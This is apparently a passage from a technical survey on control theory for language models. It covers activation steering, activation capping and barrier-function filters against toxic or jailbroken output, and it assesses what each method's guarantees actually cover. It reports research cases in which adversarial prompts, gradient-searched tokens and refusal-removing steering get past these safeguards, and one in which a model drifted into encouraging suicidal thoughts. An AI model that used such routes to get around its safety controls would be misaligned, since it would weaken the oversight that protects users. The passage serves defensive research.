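Feedback didn't reliably bring a reply to its target either. When Qwen3-4B was asked for 25.65% formality, its first sentence scored 12.27% and its second, after one correction, scored 25.24%. When it was asked for 96.31%, its first sentence scored 99.72%. Told each time that this was too formal, it changed "at once" in "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", and then back to "at once", and the scores stayed near 99.6%. This counts as a success in the experiment because the error is below the tolerance of 10 points, but the feedback left the score about 3 points above the target.

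### Outcomes that the sample misses

The theorem does not cover outcomes with probability below p under the sampled inputs. An outcome with a 1% chance of occurring in each dialogue has about a 35% chance of being absent from all 104 dialogues. The random inputs all follow one template, so an outcome that requires unusual wording may never appear.

Cheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that some inputs produce texts at both extremes of the formality scale, even though no model covered the whole scale when given requests without examples. They also caution that the guarantees don't carry over to a different distribution of inputs or openings, or to a different readout.

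A later tutorial, *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), drops this caution. It shows the result for Gemma3-4B without examples, where the controllable set covers barely half the range, and describes the rest as "provably-not-reachable". It also recommends such certificates to regulators, saying they hold "independent of any particular prompt distribution". The proof supports neither claim. A bin in the uncovered half may be reachable from most openings, or from all of them with a request that the sample didn't contain. The result shows only that, from at least one of the sampled openings, this kind of request rarely or never produced that level of formality by turn five.

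### Why the two results don't conflict

Bhargava and colleagues found that ten well-chosen tokens can make nearly any plausible token come next. Yet five turns of explicit feedback often fail to set the formality of a sentence, partly because formality depends on all the words of a reply, while Bhargava and colleagues only needed to change the token immediately after the input.

The larger difference is in how the inputs were chosen. Bhargava and colleagues searched for one string that works for one particular text. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10^48 strings of ten tokens. If one in a billion had the desired effect, about 10^39 strings would work, and a search guided by gradients could find one, while random sampling would need billions of trials. Cheng and colleagues drew ordinary requests at random and counted only outcomes that those requests produced fairly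 often and from many different openings. An output that Bhargava's search can reach can therefore easily count as uncontrollable by Cheng's measure.

### Authority over a loop

For a designer, the GenCtrl experiments concern the strength of the corrections. Suppose the error grows by 2% a step and the controller's input can't exceed 1.5:

e(t+1) = 1.02 e(t) + u(t) + w(t), with |u(t)| ≤ 1.5 and |w(t)| ≤ 1.

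In the worst case, the disturbance cancels all but 0.5 of the correction. The controller can then reduce the error only while 2% of the error is less than 0.5, that is, while the error is below 25. Above 25, a persistent disturbance makes the error grow whatever the controller does. If the correction couldn't exceed 0.9, no starting point would be safe.

A proof that assumes reminders can always cancel drift leaves out this limit. Before building the loop, the designer can sample dialogues to see whether the planned reminders ever produce the target, and the GenCtrl software also returns the inputs that did. If no reminder works, the designer can try another kind of input, such as the five examples used with Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. But each estimate applies to only one turn. A score reachable at turn 5 may be out of reach at turn 50, and a model that reaches it may not stay there.

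The premise |w| ≤ 1 limits the disturbance, so it needs a measure of how far a message can push the model. The number of tokens is a poor measure, because the Wikitext experiments show that fewer than five can be enough to make a very improbable token the most probable. The model's usual probabilities don't provide the limit either, because they describe its behavior before the message arrives. To set the limit, the designer has to know which messages will arrive.

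We can estimate ordinary users' effect on a model by sampling their conversations. With two bins, safe and unsafe, and δ = 0.05, a representative sample of about 37,000 conversations would very probably include an unsafe outcome if such outcomes occur at least once in 10,000 conversations. If none appeared, a service with a million conversations a day could still produce almost 100 unsafe ones daily. The estimate would not apply to users who search for harmful inputs the way Bhargava and colleagues searched for control tokens.

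## What does feedback on a model's activations guarantee?

A developer who runs a model can change its hidden states while it computes the next token, as well as prompt it. Researchers call this activation steering. The usual method starts with two sets of prompts that differ in one feature, such as toxic and harmless prompts. At each layer, the developer averages the activations over each set and subtracts the toxic average from the harmless one. The difference is a vector r that points from toxic text toward harmless text, and adding a positive multiple of r to the activations tends to make the output less toxic.

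Control theory fits feedback on activations better than it fits prompting, because the developer can read the state, knows the equations of every layer, and can shift the activations in any direction.

### Steering as proportional control

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat the layers as time steps. Their error e(k) is the difference between the average activations of the desired and the undesired prompts at layer k. If a steering vector u(k) is added to the undesired side, the error evolves approximately as

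e(k+1) = A(k) [e(k) − u(k)] + w(k).

A(k) is the layer's average Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. The disturbance w(k) contains what this average leaves out, such as differences between individual prompts.

A proportional controller sets u = p e, so that the push is a fixed multiple of the present error. Nguyen and colleagues show that several established steering methods have this form, because they add a multiple of the difference between two averages. They then apply a textbook result, that proportional control leaves a steady error whenever the disturbance persists. Suppose the error is a single number, each layer passes it on unchanged (A = 1), and p is 0.2. Then

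e(k+1) = 0.8 e(k) + w(k),

which is the error system from the first section. If w stays at 1, the error settles at 5, where the controller's push of 0.2 · 5 = 1 exactly cancels the disturbance. At zero error there would be no push, and w would drive the error up again. Raising p to 0.5 lowers the steady error to 2 but doesn't remove it.

An integral term adds a push proportional to the sum of all past errors, so the controller can keep pushing when the present error is zero. With an integral gain of 0.05, the error in the example settles at zero once the sum has reached 20. But the sum takes time to build up and run down, so the error overshoots. Starting at 10, it falls below zero at the eighth step and reaches −3.3 at the thirteenth before turning back. A derivative term, which responds to the change in the error from one layer to the next, is supposed to damp this overshoot, but it needs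 careful tuning. In this example, a derivative gain of 0.3 slightly increases the overshoot, from 3.3 to 3.6.

The combination is a PID controller, the most common kind in industry. Nguyen and colleagues tested all three versions on a 150-layer network with random weights and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With proportional control alone, the error levelled off before reaching zero. Adding the integral term removed this plateau but caused overshoot, which the derivative term reduced. But they plotted only the part of the error along its original direction, so error in other directions may remain when the curve is at zero.

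### What the stability proposition covers

The proposition for proportional steering is a genuine input-to-state stability result. It assumes that:

- every layer is differentiable around the activations in question;
- no average Jacobian A(k) stretches a vector by more than a factor M;
- the disturbance w(k) is bounded;
- the gain p is the same at every layer and in every direction, and q = M|1 − p| is below 1.

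It follows that

|e(k)| ≤ q^k |e(0)| + (largest |w|)/(1 − q).

The last condition is restrictive. Nguyen and colleagues' stability limits for Gemma-2-2B imply that M is about 7.4, so p must lie between 0.86 and 1.14.

The assumption about the disturbance w is harder to justify. Because the layers are nonlinear, w also contains a remainder that grows with the square of the mismatch between the steered and desired activations. The size of w therefore depends partly on the errors that the proposition is meant to bound. The paper argues that the mismatch stays small when the controller works, which is plausible but assumes part of the conclusion.

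The bounded error is also an average over a set of training prompts. To compute the vectors, the software steers each layer before it measures the average error at the next one, so this calculation uses feedback. (Methods that measure every layer without steering the earlier ones have no feedback even at this stage.) The vectors are fixed afterwards, so a user's prompt gets the same steering whether its activations are far from the target or already there.

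Nguyen and colleagues state that the loop with an integral term is input-to-state stable if q + Mh < 1, where h is the integral gain. Their proof has a sign error in a quadratic equation, and the claim is false as stated. For example, if each layer is one-dimensional and multiplies its input by −0.5, with p = 1 and h = 0.1, then q + Mh is only 0.05, but the accumulated error grows by almost 5% per layer. Real layers may behave better, since residual connections carry the error forward with its sign unchanged, but this isn't one of the proposition's conditions. The stability theorem for the full PID controller builds on the same result, so it has no valid proof either.

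PID steering can work without the theorem. On 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, it cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.5% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% in Llama-3-8B. The best proportional method reached 0.7% and 1.2%, and the difference between the two methods was about as large as the variation between runs. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points.

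### The network ends

Suppose the bound holds with a factor of 0.9 per layer. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, and 0.9^36 is about 0.023, so at most about 2% of an initial error is left when the model picks its token. If steering begins halfway through the network, up to 15% is left. The bound approaches zero only as the number of layers grows, so it doesn't guarantee that the error disappears within the model's 36 layers.

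| Factor per layer | Share of an initial error left after 36 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 70% |
| 1.02 | 204% |

The useful guarantee here is therefore a numerical bound on the error at the last layer. Stability in the usual sense is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. With a factor of 0.99 the system is stable, but most of the error remains at the output. An error of 0.001 only doubles in an unstable system with a factor of 1.02, which may not matter.

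Depth also limits the use of integral control. In the example above, a network that ended at the thirteenth layer would stop at the worst point of the overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend reducing the error quickly, with some derivative damping, because nobody knows in advance at which layer the error will settle.

The calculation starts again at the first layer for each new token, with a new initial error, so a bound on the error across layers doesn't limit how far the text can drift over a thousand tokens.

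### Planning across the layers

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) measure the error while the model is answering. They describe PID steering as effectively open-loop because it computes its control signals in advance. Their method adapts the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that balances distance from a target against the size of the intervention.

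They first run the desired prompts through the model, average the activations at each layer, and compute the layer's Jacobian there. This gives a linear approximation of how a deviation passes through the network. A backward calculation from the last layer then finds the best gain for each layer. For a single number that each layer multiplies by a, with cost weights Q on the deviation and R on the push, the calculation is

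K = aS/(S + R), S for the layer before = Q + a²RS/(S + R),

starting from S = Q at the end. With a = 1.2 and both weights at 1, the last gain is 0.60, the one before it 0.76, and the one before that 0.79. The controller pushes harder early on because later layers would amplify whatever it left uncorrected. In a real model, K is a large matrix for every layer. The gains for Qwen-2.5-14B take up 4.7 gigabytes.

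While the model writes, the software measures the feature's level at each layer by projecting the newest token's activation z onto a unit vector v, the direction of the difference between the two averages. The steering vector is

u = (target − v·z) K v.

If the target is 4 and the measured level is 1, the push is three times Kv. At a level of 4 there is no push, and above 4 the push reverses. The correction depends on the current prompt, so this is true feedback. The method slows Llama-3-8B from about 47 to 34 tokens per second.

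### How linear the layers are

The Jacobians change with the prompt, and recomputing them for every token would be too slow. The method therefore uses one set of gains for all prompts, which is reasonable only if a layer's Jacobians are similar across prompts. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B, using a score that is 1 for perfect alignment. Jacobians from unrelated prompts scored up to about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle layers, where those from related prompts scored around 0.5.

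These scores are well above those of random matrices, but the formula compares only the directions in which a layer's output changes most, not the input changes that cause this. For example, if one matrix copies the first coordinate of its input into the first coordinate of its output, and another copies the second coordinate there, they score a perfect 1 even though their outputs depend on different input coordinates.

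The paper also proves a bound on the tracking error, meaning the deviation d from the reference activations. In one dimension, and without the mismatch that arises because averaged activations don't exactly follow the model's own equations, each step of the bound reads

|d(k+1)| ≤ F|d(k)| + (L/2) d(k)²,

where F is the factor left after the correction and L measures how curved the layer is. With F = 0.6 and L = 0.2, a deviation of 3 shrinks to at most 2.7. A deviation of 5 could grow to 5.5, and the bound would keep rising from there. The bound therefore shrinks only for deviations below 4, and a prompt that starts further away has no useful guarantee.

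Nobody knows the true L for a transformer layer. Skifstad and colleagues estimated it as the largest value in sampled runs and found that the resulting bound held in ten test runs. The bound became looser with Japanese and adversarial prompts, but the actual tracking stayed stable. This is good evidence about typical behavior, but an unsampled prompt can have a larger L.

The theorem is about a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the reference activations, but the deployed controller measures only the deviation along v. It therefore doesn't correct a deviation at right angles to v, and the factor F doesn't describe what happens to that deviation.

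### The results in practice

The table gives the share of continuations that were toxic in tests by Skifstad and colleagues. They also built a version of PID steering that measures the error online.

| Model | Unsteered | Proportional (Mean-AcT) | PID, fixed vectors | PID, online | Linear-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
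| Gemma-2-9B | 4.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

In this retest, PID steering with fixed vectors showed no clear advantage over proportional steering, and neither reduced toxicity on Qwen-2.5-14B. Online measurement helped greatly on that model but hardly at all on the two smallest. The linear-quadratic method did best on all four models, and on Llama-3.1-70B, the largest tested, it cut toxicity from 5.6% to 1.1%. However, the researchers tuned all the methods themselves, so their own may have benefited.

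The best case for activation control is that the controller acts on quantities it measures in a real model, and the output usually changes in the intended direction. An engineer may reasonably use such a controller without a valid stability proof if tests cover the conditions it will operate in.

### A feature's level and the behavior it stands for

The same experiments show that a controller can reach its target and still degrade the model's output. When the online PID controller strongly steered Qwen-2.5-3B on highly toxic prompts, toxicity fell from 32% to zero. But the share of distinct word pairs in the output fell from 63% to 9%, because the model began repeating itself incoherently. The linear-quadratic controller preserved much more variety at similar targets, but in the main toxicity test it raised the perplexity of the same model's output, a measure of how improbable the text is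 under another model, from 9.0 to 22.4.

Steering toward truthfulness had a different side effect. Skifstad and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

| Model | Truthful × informative, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 → 68 | 52 → 49 |
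| Llama-3-8B | 46 → 64 | 65 → 65 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53 → 76 | 79 → 72 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55 → 85 | 83 → 75 |

The two largest models became much better at avoiding misconceptions but lost about seven points on a general knowledge exam. That drop would be surprising if v represented truthfulness in general, so v probably represents something narrower, such as the cautious style of TruthfulQA's correct answers. The gains may also be partly specific to this test, because the researchers derived v from its multiple-choice version, which contains the same questions.

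Refusal is the clearest example of a feature that can change without the expected change in behavior. To test how robust safety training is, Skifstad and colleagues steered models away from refusing harmful requests. After steering, Gemma-2-9B refused none of the 104 test requests, but only 14% of its replies gave the harmful help. The rest neither refused nor complied. Using the refusal feature to measure danger would therefore have greatly overestimated the effect of steering.

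Another approach is to steer toward a predicted outcome instead of a feature. RE-CONTROL (Kong and colleagues, 2024), as summarized by Nguyen and colleagues, trains a second network to estimate from the hidden states how good the finished answer will be. Control theorists call such an estimate a value function. While the model writes, the software adjusts the hidden states in the direction that raises the estimate most.

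This accounts for future tokens, which a target for each layer does not. A correct value function could even serve as a certificate if someone proved that the controller improves it by enough at every step from every state. But RE-CONTROL learns its value function from examples, and the adjustments raise the estimated value whether or not the estimate is right. Large adjustments are the riskiest because they can move the hidden states away from those the second network was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues also note that adjusting the hidden states adds computing time, and that local adjustments may not improve the whole answer.

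### Limiting persona drift

*The Assistant Axis*, whose authors include Anthropic researchers, applied activation control to long conversations. Three open models answered questions as themselves and in 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. The axis is the average activation for their answers as themselves minus the average over the roles they fully played. Projecting a reply's activations onto the axis measures how close the model is to its usual assistant character.

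In one simulated conversation with a user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. To prevent such drift, the researchers developed activation capping. With a unit vector v along the axis and a threshold τ, the software replaces an activation x by

x + max(0, τ − v·x) v.

If τ is 3 and the projection is 1, the software adds 2 units along the axis, but if the projection is 5, the software changes nothing. Capping reduced the harmful replies in the simulated conversation, and the paper reports fewer harmful or bizarre responses overall with no loss of capabilities.

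Unlike the tracking bounds, this guarantee needs no assumption about how the layers behave. Whatever the user has written, the software ensures that the projection is at least τ immediately after each capped layer. It guarantees only that projection at that layer. In Qwen3-32B, the researchers capped layers 46 to 53 of 64, so the projection can fall again in later layers. The persona directions they found explain only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, so most of the state can still change.

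The link between activations and behavior again rests on experiments. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, combined harmful requests in nine languages with an instruction to play a harmful character. Steering Qwen3-32B toward the assistant end, without a cap, lowered the share of replies that gave clear harmful help from 51% to 23%.

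Yoo and colleagues also computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages. The similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, while two independently calculated English axes had a similarity of 0.97. When they projected the model's default state in each language onto the English axis, only the English state was above the published threshold, and the states for languages that are rare on the web tended to be furthest below it. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter the model's ordinary behavior in every other language they tested. They didn't test how the cap would change the replies, so the replies could become safer, worse or both.

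## Can text be kept inside a safe region?

Activation capping keeps one projection of the activations above a threshold at the layer where it is applied. A barrier function allows a safe region of any shape, and under the right conditions one can prove that the system never leaves it.

### From a barrier to a filter

The barrier condition is h(next state) ≥ α h(present state), where h is positive inside the safe set. Engineers usually enforce it by placing a filter between an existing controller and the system. If the controller's input would satisfy the condition, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest input that would. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, says the filter "minimally modifies a commanded input".

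For the system e(t+1) = 1.02 e(t) + u(t), with the safe set |e| ≤ 5, h = 5 − |e| and α = 0.8, an error of 3 gives h = 2. The next h must then be at least 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the next error can be at most 3.4. A proposed input of 0.2 gives an error of 3.26, so the filter leaves it unchanged. A proposed input of 1 would give an error of 4.06, so the filter cuts the input to 0.34. It does this even though 4.06 is still safe, because the condition also limits how fast the error may approach the edge.

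The proof holds only if every point in the safe set has an input that satisfies the condition. At an error of 5, the next error would be 5.1 without control, so the input has to be −0.1 or lower. If the controller's inputs were limited to 0.05 in size, no filter could keep the system in the safe set from that point.

### Tokens, activations and turns

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies such a filter to the choice of each token. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) makes the minimal correction to the hidden states at many layers. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses barriers to correct the hidden states at one layer from token to token. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) filters whole turns of a conversation.

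| Filter | State | Readout | What the proof covers | What only tests show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyaoka and Inoue | The text so far | Sentiment classifier | The classifier's score stays positive, as long as an allowed token exists | Whether the text is positive and natural |
| Cheng and Amo Alonso | The newest token's activations at each layer | One linear probe per layer | Each probe's score is in range right after the correction | Toxicity, sentiment or language of the text |
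| Tran and colleagues | The newest token's activations at one layer | Small nonlinear networks | One approximate step respects the learned barrier | Share of harmful replies |
| Hu and colleagues | A learned representation of the dialogue | A neural barrier | Safety relative to the learned model and barrier | Resistance to attacks spread over several turns |

The next state is the present text plus one token, so the token filter can compute h for each candidate before the software chooses one, which few physical systems allow. The filter sets the probability of every token that violates the condition to zero and rescales the rest. If three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the filter blocks the first, the others rise to 60% and 40%. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this is the smallest possible change measured by KL divergence, which in this example equals −ln(0.5), or about 0.69.

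If the text starts with a positive score and an allowed token exists at every step, the score stays positive. This holds for a real model without approximating how it works. But nobody has proved that an allowed token always exists, and a filter that looks only one token ahead can lead the text to a point where no token is allowed. A newer method, *RBCBF*, combines barrier control with rollback, so it can return to an earlier point in the text and continue from there.

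In *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) tested the token filter on Llama 3 8B. They chose 50 positive openings from Reddit that the unfiltered model continued in a non-positive way. Their h is the classifier's score for "positive" minus the larger of its scores for "negative" and "neutral". GPT-5-mini then rated the finished texts from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Positiveness | Naturalness | Rejected tokens per text |
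|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0 |
| α = 0 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 368 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.363 | 0.364 | 469 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.385 | 0.327 | 575 |
| α = 1 | 0.660 | 0.324 | about 10,500 |

With α = 0 the filter is an ordinary blocklist, which rejects a token only if it would make the score negative. A higher α also limits how fast the score can approach zero, but the results hardly differ from 0 to 0.8, so this limit made little difference here. With α = 1 the filter never lets the score fall, and one text at this setting ended in a string of hashtags such as "#lovely #fun #easter".

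The classifier was also trained on complete texts, but the filter applies it to unfinished ones. In Miyaoka and Inoue's example, a filter may stop "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" before the sentence turns positive. A second version of their method checks several tokens at a time, which helps only if the sentence turns positive within those tokens.

### Barriers inside the network

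Cheng and Amo Alonso train a linear probe at each layer that converts an activation x into an estimated probability of toxicity, 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). If the estimate exceeds a limit p, the software adds the shortest vector that brings it down to p:

θ = [ln(p/(1−p)) − w·x] w / |w|².

For example, if w·x is 1, the probe's estimate is 73%. With p = 10% and |w| = 2, the correction is about −0.8w, which lowers w·x to about −2.2 and the estimate to exactly 10%. This is activation capping with a trained classifier's boundary instead of a threshold on the assistant axis.

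An earlier abstract of the same work, *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, describes the method as "guaranteed (in-probability)" to steer away from undesired meanings. The method controls the probability estimated by the probe. Even if 10% of the natural activations with an estimate of 10% lead to toxic text, the proportion may differ for activations that the method has pushed to that estimate.

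In the current version of their paper, Cheng and Amo Alonso claim a guarantee only for activations. The guarantee would extend to the text if the probe's score equaled the finished text's score for every possible activation, but they acknowledge that this rarely holds. Their probes classified toxicity with about 90% accuracy and sentiment with about 80%. Toxic and negative text decreased steadily as they lowered the limit, but even the most extreme limits didn't eliminate it.

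They also used the method to make models continue English prompts in Spanish. On prompts like those in the training data, a language classifier gave Gemma-2-2B's output an average Spanish probability of 0.91. The average fell to 0.61 on proceedings of the European Parliament and 0.29 on computer code, and the model often wrote French or Portuguese instead. Even then, each correction had moved the activation into the region that the probe classified as Spanish. The other two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, stayed at 0.89 or above.

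Tran and colleagues replace the linear probe with a small nonlinear network b, trained to be positive for safe replies and negative for harmful ones. Every token of a harmful reply counts as harmful in training, including any innocent opening words. While the model writes, the software compares the newest token's activation with the previous token's. If the change between them violates the barrier condition, the software replaces it with the nearest change u that satisfies

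∇b · u ≥ −a b,

where ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest and a sets the strength. At the default strength, a = 0.01, an activation outside the safe set has to recover only 1% of its violation per token. The violation would take about 69 tokens to halve.

The theorem assumes the controller can move the activation freely and uses a straight-line approximation for one step. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on how well the learned barriers capture safety and is not a worst-case guarantee for text.

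The measured results are strong. Tran and colleagues trained separate barriers for 14 categories of harm and tested them on held-out prompts with Qwen2-1.5B.

| Method | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| No steering | 22.77% |
| One barrier, average over the 14 | 4.74% |
| All 14 linear barriers combined | 2.89% |
| All 14 nonlinear barriers combined | 0.86% |

A smooth function combines the 14 barriers into one. Its value is always slightly below that of the smallest barrier, so if it is positive, all 14 are positive. The theorem applies to both linear and nonlinear barriers, so the improvement from 2.89% to 0.86% comes from a readout that fits the data better.

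When Tran and colleagues strengthened enforcement on the same model by raising a from 0.01 to 1, refusals of harmless requests rose from 29% to 77%, and the MMLU score fell from 55.7 to 37.8. At the default strength, prompts optimized against the defended model were much more successful than standard attacks.

Hu and colleagues built a filter for requests that become harmful only gradually over several turns. At each turn, the filter blocks a message if the barrier predicts that it would push the conversation into the unsafe region. They trained the barrier on dialogues from four such attack methods against GPT-3.5-turbo, according to *TRACE* (2026), which compares the filter with other defenses. A turn is the right time step for this problem, but the prediction relies on an embedding of the dialogue, and embeddings can miss a reversal of meaning.

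### A transformer in continuous time

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete proof of this kind. It builds on *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025). Both papers treat the network's depth as continuous time, replacing the sequence of layers with a differential equation.

The idea comes from the way a layer adds a change to its input, much as Euler's method solves a differential equation in small steps. For example, if dz/dt = −z and z starts at 1, the exact value of z after one unit of time is 0.37. Euler's method gives 0.35 with ten steps and 0.25 with two. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain that, under suitable technical conditions, a residual network with enough small steps can approximate a given equation as closely as desired. But a deployed model has a fixed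 number of layers, and their steps may not be small.

In this model the state y contains the vectors of all the tokens, which lie on an ellipsoid because normalization fixes their length. It evolves as

dy/dt = f(t, y) + g(y₁) u,

where f describes attention and the feedforward networks, and the control u moves only the first token's vector, y₁. Silvestre and colleagues compare this to putting a fixed prefix in front of the prompt, except that here the controller moves the prefix as it passes through the network.

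A classifier assigns a toxicity score s to the last token's vector, from which the model predicts the next token. If c is the highest permitted score, the clearance is h = c − s. The controller can change the clearance only indirectly, by moving the first token's vector. This changes the information that attention passes to the last token, which changes how fast the last token's vector moves. Similarly, a car's brake changes its speed immediately but its position only later.

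Silvestre and colleagues therefore limit how fast the text can approach the threshold. They require dh/dt ≥ −a h (or a similar condition with a curved function of h), so the clearance h can shrink at a rate of at most a times its current value. With a = 1, a clearance of 0.5 can fall to 0.18 after one unit of time and to 0.003 after five. It never reaches zero, but it can get so small that a slight error in the model or classifier would be enough to put the text past the threshold. Their paper proves that safe inputs exist under certain conditions, but it doesn't design a controller or include experiments.

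### The margin and its proof

Singh and colleagues add a margin ε, a minimum clearance that the system must keep. They use a Barrier Lyapunov Function, which combines the two kinds of certificate by growing to infinity as the clearance approaches the margin. One of their choices is

V(h) = ln[h/(h − ε)].

V can't fall forever, because a toxicity score can't be negative and h therefore can't exceed c. So they choose a target clearance h* above the margin and require

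dV/dt ≤ −β [V(h) − V(h*)].

When the clearance is below the target, V has to fall and the clearance has to grow, but above the target the clearance may shrink at a limited rate. Dividing this condition by the slope of V gives a minimum rate of change r(h) for the clearance. For the values in the simulation (c = 0.5, ε = 0.1, h* = 0.3, β = 2), r(h) is as follows:

| Clearance h | V(h) | Minimum dh/dt |
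|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | −0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | −0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.11 | 2.40 | 0.04 |

If the theorem's conditions hold, the clearance never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower. With a target of 0.3, a clearance that starts at 0.5 stays at or above 0.3, and one that starts at 0.2 stays at or above 0.2.

The proof uses the surplus σ = dh/dt − r(h), the amount by which the clearance's rate of change exceeds the required rate. The surplus starts at zero or above. The controller acts on the surplus's rate of change and, in the simplest case, enforces dσ/dt ≥ −σ. The surplus then can't become negative, because any negative value would make it rise. So dh/dt is always at least the rate the table requires, and V − V(h*) shrinks at least as fast as e^(−βt) whenever it is positive. V therefore never exceeds the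 larger of its starting value and V(h*). The clearance can't reach the margin, because V would have to become infinite there. If the clearance starts at 0.2, it is at least 0.28 after one unit of time.

The condition on σ is linear in u, so the filter can compute the smallest sufficient correction by dividing the shortfall by the strength of the first token's influence on the score.

### What the theorem assumes

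The classifier must be smooth enough to differentiate twice. Many classifiers aren't, and the software then has to run a smooth substitute.

Singh and colleagues claim a guarantee only when the control input has no upper limit. If the first token has little influence on the score, the formula divides by a number near zero and the correction becomes enormous. The controller must also update continuously, whereas in a real transformer it can act only once per layer.

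The guarantee holds only while the state remains in a certified region, where the first token can push the last one in every direction. Silvestre and colleagues conclude that the first token can do this for almost every choice of attention weights. But their proof considers one state at a time, and the exceptional weights may differ from state to state. Suppose, for example, that each weight p between 0 and 1 fails only at the state y = p. Then almost every weight works at any given state, but every weight fails at some state. As Singh and colleagues note, someone has to check the actual weights over the whole region.

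The score must also have a nonzero slope everywhere in that region. The slope is zero at the score's lowest point, so the region has to exclude the neighborhood of the least toxic state. A trajectory that enters this neighborhood has no guarantee until it meets the starting conditions again.

Those starting conditions exclude some prompts, because the clearance must begin above the margin and already be changing at the minimum rate. With the values above, a prompt that starts at 0.2 must already be improving by 0.12 per unit of time. The theorem doesn't cover prompts that start out toxic, which are the ones that most need a filter.

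Finally, the time steps here are the model's layers, so the guarantee covers only a single token, as in activation steering. The forward pass for the next token has to meet the starting conditions again, and a safe pass for the previous token doesn't ensure that it will.

Singh and colleagues say that their model omits discrete layers, finite precision, causal masking and random sampling. They describe the guarantees as statements about their model and its score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

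### Two tokens on a circle

The simulation has two tokens, each a point on a circle, and one attention head. The toxicity score is 1 minus the cosine of the second token's angle from a fixed safe direction. A threshold of 0.5 therefore corresponds to 60 degrees, and the margin begins at about 53 degrees. Singh and colleagues ran 150 trials, all from suitable starting points, and compared their filter with the one derived from the work of Silvestre and colleagues.

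| | Older filter | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the threshold | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Mean closest approach | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Trials that crossed the threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Trials that breached the margin of 0.1 | no margin set | 1.3% |
| Control effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The new filter kept a much larger distance, as intended, but two of the 150 trials breached the margin. The theorem rules out breaches only for continuous control, and the simulation updates the control at intervals. Singh and colleagues consider the intervals a plausible cause, because the requirement changes very sharply near the margin, but they haven't yet tested shorter intervals.

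The larger distance took about 56 times as much control effort. At a steady speed of 24.2, the first token would go around its circle almost four times per unit of time. The simulation doesn't produce text, so it is hard to know how movement this fast would affect the text of a real model.

The paper also proves that the filter tolerates small disturbances if they act through the first token. For the values above, a disturbance that can reduce the growth of the clearance by 0.1 lowers the floor from 0.3 to about 0.23. For disturbances larger than about 0.12, there is no guaranteed floor above the margin. In another 40 trials with a worst-case disturbance of size 0.1, the clearance fell below zero in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the older one. A user's message enters through the starting state, so it isn't a disturbance of this kind.

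### From the score to harm

All of these filters bound a score. If a harmful text is scored as harmless, the filter lets it through and the theorem is still true. Better control can't fix this, because the controller has no other information about harm.

Suppose the software runs a smooth substitute for the original classifier, and their scores never differ by more than η. Singh and colleagues show that a margin of ε for the substitute then guarantees a margin of ε − η for the original. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.04, the guaranteed margin is 0.06. The same calculation would work for the gap between the classifier and actual harm if anyone could bound the largest error. But a single threat with a toxicity score near zero makes that error far larger than any practical margin.

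A filter may still be useful even if its classifier is imperfect. If a model gives 10,000 replies, 200 of them harmful, and the filter blocks 95% of the harmful ones, only 10 harmful replies get through. Doctors also rely on tests with known error rates. A known error rate is a weaker guarantee than invariance, but unlike the invariance theorem, it is about harm.

However, the classifier's error rate has to be measured on text that the filter has shaped to satisfy the classifier. The error rate on ordinary text may not apply, as the French output that passed as Spanish inside Gemma suggests. A filter that searches through candidates also gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If the filter examines 20 harmful continuations and the classifier wrongly passes each with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 18%, provided the errors are independent.

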